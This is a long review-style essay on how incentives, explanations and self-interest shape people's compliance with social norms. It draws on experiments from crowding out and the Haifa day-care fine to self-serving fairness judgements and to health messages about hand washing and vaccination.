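If people supply an inner reason for acting when outside reasons are weak, strong outside reasons might weaken the inner one. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) tested this in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, with 51 preschool children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate with a gold seal and ribbon for drawing. Others received the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest received nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens were put out in the classroom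 again, with no certificates on offer. The children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about half as much of their free time drawing as the others did. Because the surprise certificate had no such effect, the researchers attributed the difference to the experience of drawing in order to get something.

Economists call this effect crowding out, because an outside incentive pushes out a motive people already had. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. When people expected a prize or payment for doing an interesting task, they did less of it afterwards in their free time. Unexpected rewards had no such effect, and praise made people more interested. The psychologists Judy Cameron and David Pierce had earlier combined many of the same experiments and concluded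 that rewards do little harm overall. Part of the dispute is over dull tasks, which Cameron and Pierce had included but Deci and colleagues analysed separately, because a reward can hardly reduce people's interest in a task they already find dull.

Almost all of this evidence is about enjoyment, which is what Ryan and Deci mean by intrinsic motivation. People draw because they enjoy it, for example, and have no duty to do so. Enjoyment is seldom why people follow a norm that demands sacrifice, so a reward for following it has little enjoyment to crowd out. The reward could still crowd out their sense that they ought to follow the norm.

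### The day-care fine

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind without extra pay. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They removed it at the start of the seventeenth week. Averages calculated from the published weekly counts show what happened:

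| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, fine removed | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled after the fine was introduced and did not fall when it ended. But with about 34 children in each centre, late pick-ups rose only from roughly one in twenty to one in nine, so most parents still arrived on time. The norm of punctuality mainly benefits the teacher, and a parent who follows it gives up some flexibility and gets little in return.

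The best-known explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy without guilt. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high once the fine was gone, when the teacher's time should have become a kindness again. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini have to suppose a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity".

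Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which parents are entirely selfish. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have avoided being late for fear of something worse than a fine, such as the centre expelling their child. On this account, they inferred from the small fine that the manager was mild and would probably do nothing worse. They tested her patience over the next few weeks, found that nothing else happened, and had no reason to change when the fine was removed. This explains the last four weeks more easily. If this is right, the fine did not destroy an internalised norm, because the parents had been complying out of caution. Gneezy and Rustichini say they cannot rule out either explanation with their data.

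Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues later turned the day-care study into an online survey, *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, in which people read about the situation and said how they would act. In the initial results, a fine reduced the lateness that people expected of themselves, contrary to the day-care finding, and their moral and social concerns about lateness did not shift as the original explanation predicts. However, respondents were only imagining a fine, and they may be less punctual in practice than they said they would be.

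### Paying children to eat fruit

In *Habit formation in children*, Loewenstein, Price and Volpp (2016) found that a small reward could have a lasting benefit. At 40 elementary schools in Utah, with about 8,000 pupils, children received a token worth 25 cents if they ate at least one serving of fruit or vegetables with a school lunch. Some schools gave out tokens for three weeks and others for five. Research assistants stood by the bins and recorded what each child had eaten.

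| Children eating at least one serving | Three-week schools | Five-week schools |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tokens | 39.9% | 37.6% |
| While tokens were available | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| First month afterwards | 49.6% | 58.5% |
| Second month afterwards | 48.1% | 54.0% |

Most of the improvement disappeared, but children still ate more fruit and vegetables than before. In the second month, the three-week schools had kept about a fifth of their gain and the five-week schools about two-fifths. Consumption did not fall below its starting level, as it should have if tokens had crowded out an existing wish to eat well.

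The study had no comparison schools without tokens, but schools began at different times over 18 months, so an outside change is less likely to explain the result. The assistants also stayed in the lunchroom after the tokens ended, so some children may have eaten their carrots to please them. However, an earlier study that offered similar rewards on only five days also kept observers in place, and consumption still returned to its old level within four weeks.

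Even a lasting change does not necessarily mean that the children had internalised a norm. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that eating fruit may have become automatic, children may have found they liked it, or it may have become more acceptable among their friends. If habit were the main reason, five weeks of tokens should have worked better than three. Five weeks did appear to work better, but the difference was too uncertain to show whether habit was the main reason.

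Results for adults are just as mixed. In one experiment, students who were paid to visit the gym nine times went about 0.6 more times per week afterwards than students who were paid little or nothing. A repeat of the experiment found less than half that effect, and it faded over the winter holiday. Among smokers offered up to $750 to quit, 14.7 per cent had quit after a year, compared with 5.0 per cent of a comparison group. Six months after the payments stopped, the figures were 9.4 and 3.6 per cent. People paid to lose weight regained most of what they had lost.

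### Why some incentives leave something behind

Eating fruit, exercising and quitting smoking benefit the person who does them, whereas parents who arrive on time mostly benefit the teacher. Incentives might work better for prudential norms, plausibly because an incentive can get someone to try a behaviour and the private benefit can then keep her doing it. A child who ate peas for a token may find that she likes them, but a parent who arrives on time to avoid a fine discovers no similar pleasure in being punctual.

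But losing weight is prudential too, and the progress people made didn't last. Lepper's children enjoyed drawing, and promising them a certificate made them draw less. The groups also differed in their initial motivation. About three-fifths of the Utah children were eating no fruit or vegetables at lunch, so they had little motivation to crowd out, while Lepper's children already liked drawing and most Haifa parents already arrived on time. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because none of them offered the same incentive for a prudential norm and for one that demands sacrifice, to people equally willing to follow both.

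The size of an incentive affects compliance and later behaviour differently. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness while it was in force. The day-care fine was smaller than a parking fine in Israel, which was then 75 shekels. In another of their experiments, people who received a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an intelligence test did worse than people offered nothing for their answers. Insufficient justification, however, predicts that a large incentive will have less effect after it ends. The two claims are compatible because a small incentive can still secure compliance, as when every child in the toy experiment obeyed a mild threat. The day-care fine was too small to make parents punctual, so they had no new punctuality to explain to themselves. It may instead have given them an excuse for being late.

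The same certificate reduced drawing when the researchers promised it but not when it came as a surprise, so the size of the reward cannot explain the difference. It mattered what the children thought they were drawing for. The day-care notice said only that some parents had been coming late and that the centre would fine them, without mentioning the teacher who had to wait. In Utah, by contrast, the assistants told the children why they were handing out tokens.

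### Pointing out the effect on others

The psychologist Martin Hoffman built an account of moral development around this kind of explanation. He distinguished three ways parents discipline a child who has hurt someone. They can use force, threats or the removal of privileges (power assertion), show coldness or disappointment (love withdrawal), or point out how the other person feels and that the child caused it (induction). A parent using induction might say, "He's crying because you pushed him, and he was proud of that tower."

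Hoffman thought induction works through empathy. The child looks at the crying boy, feels some of his distress, and learns that she is responsible, which turns the distress into guilt. With repetition, she comes to feel guilty at the mere thought of pushing someone. She remembers the reason better than she remembers a parent giving it, so the rule comes to seem her own. A parent still needs to apply some pressure, or the child won't listen, but too much makes her think about her own punishment. Hoffman therefore agreed with Aronson and Carlsmith that a parent should use no more force than necessary. But they thought the child explains her restraint by deciding she likes the toy less, while Hoffman thought she comes to care about the boy.

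If Hoffman is right, a child can internalise a norm that does not benefit her. The empathic route should work best for norms that protect someone else, because the parent can point to someone the child has hurt, which is not possible when she refuses to eat her vegetables.

The evidence for this is mostly correlational. Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein (1967) compared parents' discipline with several measures of 12- and 13-year-olds' moral development, including guilt and willingness to admit wrongdoing. In middle-class families, children tended to score higher if their mothers often used induction and lower if their mothers relied on power assertion. The pattern was much less clear in working-class families, and fathers' methods seemed to matter little. Parents may also find it easier to reason with a child who is already considerate.

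Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied a similar measure in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. The town consulted parents beforehand and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The mayor told the council about a parent who had been seen shopping at Monoprix, then arrived an hour late and did not apologise. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of roughly 40 per cent.

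Deschamps and Pénin think that appealing to the staff's interests helped to prevent crowding out, and may even have strengthened parents' sense of duty. But the fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Parents therefore faced harsher penalties than in Haifa as well as having a better reason to be punctual, and there were no centres without the fine for comparison. The fine was still in force when the researchers counted, so their figures measure compliance under a penalty, not whether parents would have stayed punctual without it.

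## Adults who choose the fairness rule that pays them

Adults know more than one rule of fair sharing, and the rules can conflict. If one person does three times as much work as another, equal pay is fair under one common rule, and pay in proportion to work is fair under another. The children with stickers had to choose between being fair and keeping more for themselves, but an adult may be able to do both by choosing the rule that gives her more. Experiments on this choice mostly measure which norms people endorse, though some also measure whether people follow them.

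DeScioli, Massenkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Equity or equality?*, paid people to copy out text in pairs. According to Newswise's *People change their moral values to benefit themselves over others* (2014), the "Typist" copied three paragraphs and the "Checker" copied one of them. If their versions matched, they earned a reward, which the Typist divided either equally or in proportion to the work, with 75 per cent for the Typist and 25 per cent for the Checker. Both then rated how fair and moral each division was. Typists thought the proportional division was fairer, while Checkers thought the equal one was.

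The researchers assigned the roles at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have started with different values. In a second experiment they also collected ratings before participants knew their roles, and found that people's views moved within minutes towards the rule that paid them more. In a third, both partners copied a single paragraph, which left the Typist no argument for a larger share. The Statesman, Stony Brook University's student newspaper, gives the Typists' choices:

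| Experiment | Paragraphs copied (Typist, Checker) | Typists who took 75 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 72% |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 22% |

In the third experiment, 78 per cent of Typists gave up a quarter of the reward, and Typists' moral judgements no longer shifted in their own favour. Self-interest influenced which of two respectable rules people endorsed, but when only one rule was plausible, most people followed it even though it cost them money. DeScioli and colleagues think people want both to gain and to persuade others that they are in the right, and nobody would be persuaded by a claim to three-quarters of the money for half the work.

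The psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis had found a similar bias in 1979. They asked students to imagine that one person had worked seven hours and earned $25, and to say what someone who had worked ten hours should get. Equal pay would be $25, and equal hourly pay would be about $35.70. The students' average answer was $30.29 when they imagined that the other person had worked longer, and $35.24 when they imagined that they had. *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (Rabin, 1995) quotes a later passage in which Messick and Sentis suggest that people try out several conceptions of fairness and keep the one whose result they like best, so that whatever they choose is fair by some standard.

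### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

A Typist who calls the proportional split fairer may only be defending her choice, but an experiment on a lawsuit gives better evidence that such judgements are sincere. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the papers from a case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess, and said what settlement would be fair. They then tried to settle while legal costs mounted. If they failed, the judge's award applied.

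Among students who learned their side before reading the papers, the motorcyclists guessed an award about $18,600 higher on average than the drivers did, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Among students who read the same papers before learning their side, the average gap was about $6,900, and only 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle.

When the students made their guesses, they all had the same papers, an assigned side and the same money at stake. If they had just been arguing for their own side, it should have made no difference whether they learned which side they were on before or after reading the papers. Those who knew from the start must have read the evidence differently, perhaps by looking harder for flaws in the other side's arguments. Their guesses also cost them money in lost bonuses and legal fees, so they had little reason to fake them.

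*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this work, also attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. In a later experiment with the same lawsuit, 4 per cent of negotiations ended without a settlement when students first listed the weaknesses in their own case, compared with 35 per cent when they did not. The review also describes pay talks in Pennsylvania, where teachers' unions and school boards each tended to compare local salaries with those in districts that suited their argument. Negotiators have tactical reasons to do this, so the field study is weaker evidence of what either side believed. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found the same bias in a simulated wage dispute in which a strike cost both sides money.

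### Morality as a preference and as a constraint

Rabin, an economist, asked what kind of moral motive would lead someone to treat evidence this way. A person with what he calls a moral preference cares directly about harm to others, much as she cares about her own comfort. Under a moral constraint, she pursues her own interest but accepts a rule against doing things that are too likely to cause harm. Rabin observes that people "pursue preferences; they seek to circumvent constraints." A shopper is always glad to learn whether grapes taste good, but if she is under a moral constraint, she may be less eager to learn whether the grower exploits farm workers. A meat-eater may feel the same about learning how farm animals are treated.

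In Rabin's model, an activity gives someone enjoyment v, a number between 0 and 1, and causes a harm of size 1 with probability q. Someone with a moral preference values the activity at v − q, so she goes ahead if q is no greater than v. Someone under a moral constraint values it at the full v but abstains if q is above a limit. Rabin sets the limit at v, so the two people act the same way whenever they have the same beliefs about q.

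They differ in what they want to find out. Suppose that v is 0.4 and that each can learn as much or as little as she likes for free:

| Initial probability of harm | Motive | Goes ahead | Causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Preference | 70% of the time | Never |
| 0.3 | Constraint | Always | 30% of the time |
| 0.7 | Preference | 30% of the time | Never |
| 0.7 | Constraint | 50% of the time | 20% of the time |

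The person with the preference always finds out the truth and goes ahead only when the activity is harmless. When the risk of harm is 0.3, the person under the constraint is already allowed to go ahead, and more information could only change that, so she stops looking. When the risk is 0.7, she needs an excuse, and her best plan is to look for evidence that will leave her, half the time, believing the risk is exactly 0.4 and so going ahead. The other half of the time she becomes certain of harm and abstains. The evidence always supports her beliefs, but she chooses which evidence to collect. Rabin proves that, whatever information costs, a person under a constraint causes at least as much harm as her counterpart with a preference.

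Both people have internalised a norm in the usual sense, but only the one with the preference cares about what the norm protects. The other is more like the lodger who cleans the kitchen to avoid guilt and might be relieved not to notice the mess.

Based on the model, Rabin recommends that people work out what is right before they know what they will have to give up for it. His motto is "Get 'em while they're disinterested." Babcock's students who read the case before learning their side behaved as he would expect. DeScioli's participants are harder to explain, because they also gave a verdict in advance but then changed it. Changing may have been easier for them, since they only had to switch between two familiar rules, whereas the students would have had to reread a whole case. Rabin concedes that self-serving reasoning can undo earlier moral education, though he thinks people will not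 always be clever enough to do this.

The model also suggests that a simple rule can do more good than one that requires judgment. Rabin imagines two religions that agree on which paupers deserve a dollar. One requires believers to judge by a single visible sign, and the other to weigh everything relevant. Believers who weigh everything could make better decisions, but they can also look for reasons to keep the dollar. If the sign is right at least two times in three, the simple rule does more good. A norm that demands sacrifice may therefore be easier to comply with if it leaves little to interpretation, as when DeScioli's partners had done equal work.

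### Choosing not to know

Rabin was uneasy about his model's assumption that people consciously choose not to turn over a sheet of paper that would show them whom they will hurt. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published an experiment very like this. In the basic version, a player chose between $6 for herself with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each of them. About a quarter took the $6. In another version, she saw that one option paid her $6 and the other $5, but not which was better for the stranger. The $6 option was equally likely to give the stranger $1 or $5, and she could find out which by clicking a button, free of charge. Nearly half the players did not click. When the $6 option left the stranger with $1, 63 per cent took it.

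Players who cared only about money would have taken the $6 with or without the facts, so they cannot explain why selfish choices became so much more common. Some players who would have shared if they had been shown the facts must have taken the $6 when they could avoid them. The experiment was small, but many researchers have since repeated it in some form. A 2023 meta-analysis of these studies by Linh Vu and colleagues, covering more than 6,000 participants, found that 40 per cent chose not to learn the facts when they had the option. Having that option reduced generous choices by about 16 percentage points. People who chose to learn the facts made generous choices 7 points more often than people who received them automatically, so the option partly separated generous people from the rest. The researchers think that some people avoid the information to protect their self-image, and that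 others simply don't pay attention.

On Bicchieri's account of norms, people can also excuse themselves from a norm through their beliefs about one another. A person who wants to be honest only if others are can excuse a lie by deciding that everybody lies. In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe the Norm Does Not Apply*, Bicchieri, Eugen Dimant and Silvia Sonderegger found that people who could earn more by lying distorted their beliefs about the norm in ways that made lying easier to excuse. Such a person still accepts the norm of honesty, and may even condemn someone who lies where most people are honest, but she has come to believe that the norm's conditions don't hold in her own situation.

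### Self-interest and political attitudes

In reviews published around 1990, the political psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk found that people's material interests only weakly predicted their views on issues such as school busing and government benefits. General values and party loyalties predicted those views much better. The main exceptions involved large and obvious stakes, such as a ballot measure to cut homeowners' property taxes. If people readily adopted the fairness rules that benefit them, their interests should have predicted their views more strongly across issues.

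Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban replied that this research defines self-interest too narrowly and hides much of its effect. Researchers often compare only people who share an ideology or party. If a poor man becomes an egalitarian partly because equality would benefit him, comparing him only with other egalitarians hides that influence. Weeden and Kurzban also count interests other than income. Kubinski (2016), in *Coalitional Bargaining over Fairness*, reports their finding that opposition to policies such as government help for minorities is strongest among less educated members of dominant groups, who might expect to lose most from extra competition.

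Their point about ideology is good, but it does not show that interests produce ideology, because families and neighbours can pass on both an income and a set of values. Experiments avoid this problem by changing a person's position but not her upbringing. Kubinski cites one in which Brown-Iannuzzi and colleagues changed how well off people felt compared with others, which moved their support for redistribution in the self-interested direction. Sznycer, Lopez Seal and colleagues (2017), in *Support for redistribution is shaped by compassion, envy, and self-interest*, found that expected personal gain was one of three motives behind such support. Political attitudes thus seem to follow self-interest somewhat, but much less closely than DeScioli's Typists did.

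The difference may arise partly because survey respondents seldom have to act on their answers. Kubinski describes an experiment by Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval in which people judged what was fair in several games, first hypothetically and then when they played for money. Their judgements became more self-serving once the money was real, and those whose behaviour departed most from what they had said they would do also revised their idea of fairness the most. However, they did not call their most blatantly selfish choices fair.

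Kubinski's own experiment tested whether people adjust their principles to match the support they expect. Groups split into two roles with opposed interests voted on how to share a reward. He found some evidence that people made more self-serving proposals when more of the group shared their interest. He also found signs of both unconscious bias and deliberate strategy, so some of these ratings may not be sincere.

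### Weighing money against norms

Most of these studies record only one decision per person. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, followed people for weeks to estimate how much money and norms each influence them. University students in China and Spain played one of the games once a day for 35 days, taking points from a common pool in groups of six. The group did best if each player took 14 points, but if everyone pursued their own profit, each would take 24. Before choosing each day, players said how much a person should take, how much they expected others to take, and how much they thought others would want them to take.

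The researchers used a model that Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee (2024) explain term by term in *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change*. A player wants to earn points, but she suffers if she departs from her personal norm, from what she expects others to do or from what she thinks they approve of. Her suffering grows disproportionately the further she departs. Her best choice is therefore a weighted average of four amounts. Suppose taking 24 points would earn her the most, she thinks 14 is right, she thinks others approve of 18 and she expects them to take 20. If the respective weights were 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, she would take 17.6.

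Gavrilets and colleagues estimated the real weights separately for each player and averaged them. They did the same for another game, in which six players started with 100 points each and had to spend 300 in total to avert a disaster. Across all the experiments, the personal norm had the largest or second-largest weight, and material payoff had the smallest or second-smallest.

That seems to leave little room for self-interest, but Rabin's model may be a reason for caution. If people bend their beliefs to suit themselves, a researcher who takes those beliefs as given will overestimate the influence of morality. The daily questions recorded what players thought was right after any such bending. The model of Gavrilets and colleagues includes one kind of bending, in which a player who takes more than she thinks is right moves her personal norm towards what she took. They found this effect in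 every experiment. Even so, personal norms in the pool game levelled off well below what players were taking, so players did not fully excuse what they took.

Personal norms had more weight in the disaster game than in the pool game. In the disaster game, contributing the fair share of 50 points was the most profitable choice if the other five players contributed theirs. Even at the lower of the two risks, a 60 per cent chance of losing everything, a player who contributed 50 would keep 50 for certain, while one who contributed nothing would keep 40 on average. In the pool game, restraint reduced a player's points. We would expect this if norms that benefit the follower are easier to comply with, but Gavrilets and colleagues point out that the fair share was also much more obvious in the disaster game, and falling short had more severe consequences.

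In some versions of the pool game, players saw a daily message that the group would earn most if everyone took 14. The message lowered the amount that players in both countries thought it was right to take. Players in China also took less. In Spain the average amount taken did not change, because players who scored as selfish or as rule-breakers on separate tests took more than similar players who saw no message. Other players followed the message at first but stopped once they saw that others weren't following it, much like Bicchieri's conditional followers.

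### Picking a norm and internalising it

Typists and Checkers already knew both rules and probably accepted each in some settings. Their choice is evidence that, among norms people already know, they more readily endorse the one that benefits them, but it is poor evidence that they internalised that norm. A Typist who had come to value proportionality for its own sake would still think pay should match work if she became a Checker the next day and earned less as a result. DeScioli and colleagues did not test this, but participants changed their opinions within minutes of learning their roles and might well change them back as quickly.

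A better place to look for internalised norms is among the players Gavrilets and colleagues call stubborn, whose view of the right amount to take stayed the same from round to round whatever the others did. In the pool game without the message, stubborn players in Spain gave their own norm great weight and took less than other people, at a cost to themselves. Stubborn players in China held their views just as steadily but largely ignored them when making decisions, and took about as much as everyone else.

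## Hand washing and infection control: appeals to one's own health and to other people's

In the experiments on fairness, people chose between rules that paid them different amounts. A health campaign usually recommends a single act, but it can give different reasons for it. People can give up meat for their own health or for the animals' sake, and a nurse can wash her hands to protect herself or her patients. If researchers change only the reason, the act takes the same effort, so a difference in compliance should come from the message. Most experiments of this kind measure compliance, or only the intention to comply, over a few minutes to a few weeks.

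### Signs above the soap

Grant and Hofmann (2011), in *It's Not All About Me*, tested both appeals in an American hospital. They randomly assigned one of three signs to each of 66 soap and gel dispensers. One sign read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases." Another replaced "you" with "patients", and the third carried a slogan the hospital's managers had written, "Gel in, wash out." A hospital team that did not know the hypothesis weighed the bags in the dispensers to measure how much soap and gel people used in the two weeks before and the two weeks after the signs went up.

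Weighing soap cannot show who used it, and a doctor might read one sign but use another dispenser. So nine months later, Grant and Hofmann put the "you" sign in four other units of the hospital and the "patients" sign in four similar units. In each unit, an observer with nursing training secretly recorded whether staff cleaned their hands before and after touching a patient.

| Measure | Sign | Before | After |
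|---|---|---|---|
| Share of soap or gel used | "You" | 35.5% | 34.0% |
| Share of soap or gel used | "Patients" | 37.3% | 54.2% |
| Share of soap or gel used | Managers' slogan | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| Hands cleaned when required | "You" | 80.0% | 79.7% |
| Hands cleaned when required | "Patients" | 80.7% | 89.2% |

Only the "patients" sign made a clear difference, and it did so on both measures. However, the second experiment is weaker evidence that the "you" sign did nothing. Support staff, such as technicians and social workers, cleaned their hands less often after that sign went up, which hid an improvement among the others. According to the published counts, hand cleaning among doctors and nurses alone rose from 79 to 85 per cent with the "you" sign and from 78 to 89 per cent with the "patients" sign. The numbers are small, so the rise with the "you" sign could easily be chance.

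Grant and Hofmann think the personal warning failed because health workers believe they are safe. They quote a physician who said, "We doctors wear magic white coats." People who work among the sick may need such a belief to feel secure, and their experience seems to confirm it. A nurse can remember many times when she skipped washing and stayed well, but can seldom trace an illness to unwashed hands. She has no such reason to think her patients are safe, since they are already ill and she is trained to be careful with them.

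The sign about patients also resembles what Hoffman called induction, in which a parent points out whom a child's behaviour hurts. But the two signs differed in how many people they mentioned, since "you" refers to one person and "patients" to many. Grant and Hofmann doubt that the larger number explains the result, because people are often more willing to help one person than several, but they did not test this possibility.

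### "Don't get it" and "don't spread it"

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Jordan, Yoeli and Rand repeated the comparison with people who had no professional duty to protect anyone. In *Don't get it or don't spread it* (2021), they showed American volunteers a text and a flier that described the virus as a threat to the reader ("you"), to "your community", or to both. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they intended to take precautions such as washing their hands more often and staying at home. In April, the researchers also asked about these intentions before showing the message.

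| | Personal message | Public message | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 March 2020: average intention after the message | 79.9 | 82.5 | 81.1 |
| 17–30 April 2020: increase after the message | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

In March, when the United States had fewer than 2,000 confirmed cases, the public message did better than the personal one by less than three points. By the second half of April, when there were more than 500,000 cases, the three messages worked about equally well.

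Jordan and colleagues say that their data cannot explain why the advantage of appeals to protect others disappeared between March and April. One possibility is that people thought themselves safe in March but no longer did by April. Ceylan and Hayran (2021) report a finding on social distancing that fits this explanation. In *Message Framing Effects on Individuals' Social Distancing and Helping Behavior*, they found that appeals to protect others have a greater advantage among people who are less afraid of the virus. But Jordan and colleagues had also changed the fliers and the list of precautions between March and April, and in April they asked what people would do after stay-at-home orders ended. No message measurably changed how threatened people felt, either for themselves or for their community.

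The answers did show that concern for others mattered. People who saw a larger threat to the community intended to take more precautions, and the threat they saw to themselves was a weaker predictor. Those who had shared more money with an anonymous stranger in experiments years earlier also intended to take more precautions, though the relationship was weak. Most people probably had both motives. In a survey cited in *Testing persuasive messaging to encourage COVID-19 risk reduction*, over 80 per cent of respondents in North America and Europe said they kept their distance to protect themselves and to protect others.

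People may say they intend to take precautions and then not do so, and a message about protecting the community may mainly make them reluctant to admit that they won't. Jordan and colleagues therefore also tested the messages in an email newsletter with 152,556 subscribers, inviting them to install an app that warned people who had been near someone infected. Among those who opened the email, 6.3 per cent clicked the link when the message described the benefit to themselves, 6.6 per cent when it described the benefit to others, and 7.3 per cent when it described both. But the newsletter's publisher had divided subscribers by surname and sent each version on a different day with different news, so these small differences may not be due to the messages.

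Other researchers have found that the effect of appealing to other people's health depends on who those people are. Jordan and colleagues describe a field experiment on Facebook by Banker and Park, in which fewer people clicked on an advertisement with the words "protect your community" than on one with "protect yourself". "Protect your loved ones" did as well as "protect yourself". In Denmark, Falco and Zaccagni sent text messages asking people to stay at home. Only messages that mentioned a threat to the recipient or the recipient's family strengthened people's intentions to do so, and no version clearly changed what people later reported doing.

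The most recent meta-analysis found almost no difference between the appeals. Grimani, Antonopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational effectiveness of prosocial public health messaging to reduce respiratory infection risk*, reviewed 36 randomised trials and could combine results from 21 of them. Compared with control groups, messages about protecting the public raised intentions by 0.08 standard deviations, messages about loved ones by 0.09 and messages about oneself by 0.08. An effect of 0.08 is so tiny that the average person who saw the message would have stronger intentions than only about 53 per cent of those who did not.

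Grimani and colleagues nevertheless recommend appeals to protect others, partly because 26 of the 36 trials reported a positive effect. That count is poor evidence that such appeals work better than appeals to self-interest, because a trial could count as positive if the message only did better than no message. The combined estimates are almost identical, and the researchers rate their confidence in them as low. They also left hand washing out of the combined estimate because its results were inconsistent. All the trials came from high-income countries, the search for them ended in March 2022, and none of the combined results measured what people actually did.

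### Vaccination and the temptation to free-ride

Vaccination makes the two appeals harder to separate, because one person's benefit depends on how many others are vaccinated. Suppose flu would cause someone 100 units of misery, and a fully effective jab causes her 2 through lost time and discomfort. If she has a 10 per cent chance of catching flu without the jab, it spares her 10 units on average, far more than the 2 it causes. If most of her neighbours are vaccinated and her risk falls to 1 per cent, it spares her only 1. A purely self-interested person would then leave vaccination to the neighbours, although everyone would be worse off if they all did the same. A vaccination norm can therefore benefit its follower when few people comply but become a norm of mutual advantage when most do.

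Betsch, Böhm and colleagues (2017), in *On the benefits of explaining herd immunity in vaccine advocacy*, point out that explaining this indirect protection could lead people to get vaccinated to protect others or to rely on others to protect them. They tested the explanation online with 2,107 people in seven countries and found that it increased willingness to be vaccinated. According to *Social nudges for vaccination*, which describes the experiment, such explanations seem to work best when they stress the protection of others and show visually how it works. Böhm, Meier and colleagues (2019), in *The willingness to vaccinate increases when vaccination protects others*, found that people are more willing to protect someone who is too ill for a vaccine than someone who has refused it, which suggests that concern for others has limits.

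*Limits of the social-benefit motive among high-risk patients* (Isler, Isler and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment that offered free flu vaccination to patients leaving a hospital in Istanbul and recorded whether they got vaccinated. Each patient was first given one of two pamphlets at random. Both said that the vaccine would protect the patient, and one added that it would make the patient less likely to infect other people. The results below are for the 222 patients who had not already had that season's vaccine.

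| Patients who accepted the vaccine | "Protect yourself" | "Protect those around you" |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 49 of 116 (42%) | 36 of 106 (34%) |
| Thought they were at high risk | 16 of 25 (64%) | 7 of 26 (27%) |
| Thought they were at low risk | 33 of 91 (36%) | 29 of 80 (36%) |

The overall difference could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference among patients who thought they were at high risk, but Isler and colleagues found that difference in an exploratory analysis of only 51 people, and they asked about risk after the decision.

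This partly supports Grant and Hofmann's explanation. Patients who felt vulnerable responded better to the appeal to self-interest, and most of the others wrongly felt safe. Doctors classed 159 of the 222 as at high risk, but only 51 thought they were. However, the two pamphlets did equally well among the patients who felt safe. If feeling safe were enough to make an appeal to others more persuasive, the second pamphlet should have done better with them.

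When patients explained why they had accepted the vaccine, 67 per cent mentioned protecting themselves and 5 per cent mentioned protecting others. Every participant also received a ticket that friends or relatives could use for a free vaccination, but nobody used one. Patients may have forgotten to pass the tickets on, or their relatives may not have wanted to come to the hospital, but there is no sign here that patients strongly wanted to protect other people.

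A much larger trial of vaccination messages also supports appealing to people's own health. Before the 2022–23 flu season, the Danish NUDGE-FLU trial assigned more than 960,000 people aged 65 and over to usual care or to one of nine electronic letters. *Does influenza vaccination contribute to the prevention of cardiovascular events?* reports that the letter about the vaccine's possible benefits for the heart raised vaccination the most, even among people without heart disease. The trial tested a range of behavioural techniques and did not directly compare appeals to self-interest with appeals to concern for others. The heart letter may also have worked because it told people something new.

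Much of the disagreement may arise because hospital staff and patients are in different positions. A nurse is responsible for people who are more vulnerable than she is, whereas a patient with a chronic illness may be the most vulnerable person in the household. Nursing-home staff are more like the nurse, and in *Promoting Influenza Vaccination among Staff of Nursing Homes According to Behavioral Insights*, more of them had a flu jab after receiving a letter about their responsibility towards frail people and colleagues. But prominent people had signed the letter, and a leaflet came with it, so the appeal to responsibility may not have been what persuaded them.

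### Saving money and feeling good

An appeal to other people's health may also work better because complying with it makes people look good, to themselves or to those around them. A nurse who cleans her hands for her patients' sake can expect more approval than one who does it for her own. In *Comparing the effectiveness of monetary versus moral motives in environmental campaigning*, Bolderdijk, Steg and colleagues (2013) studied the wish to think well of oneself. Properly inflated tyres save fuel, which saves the driver money and reduces pollution. The researchers asked 98 Dutch drivers to imagine checking their tyres after reading a sign that mentioned one of these benefits. Drivers expected to feel slightly better if the sign mentioned the environment, although the difference could be chance. In a second study, 51 students showed the same preference more clearly. It was stronger among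 students who had just circled words such as "I" and "me" in a story, a task meant to make them think about themselves.

The drivers had also rated a small cut in fuel costs as slightly more worthwhile than an equal cut in emissions. They valued the money but did not expect to feel as good about acting to save it.

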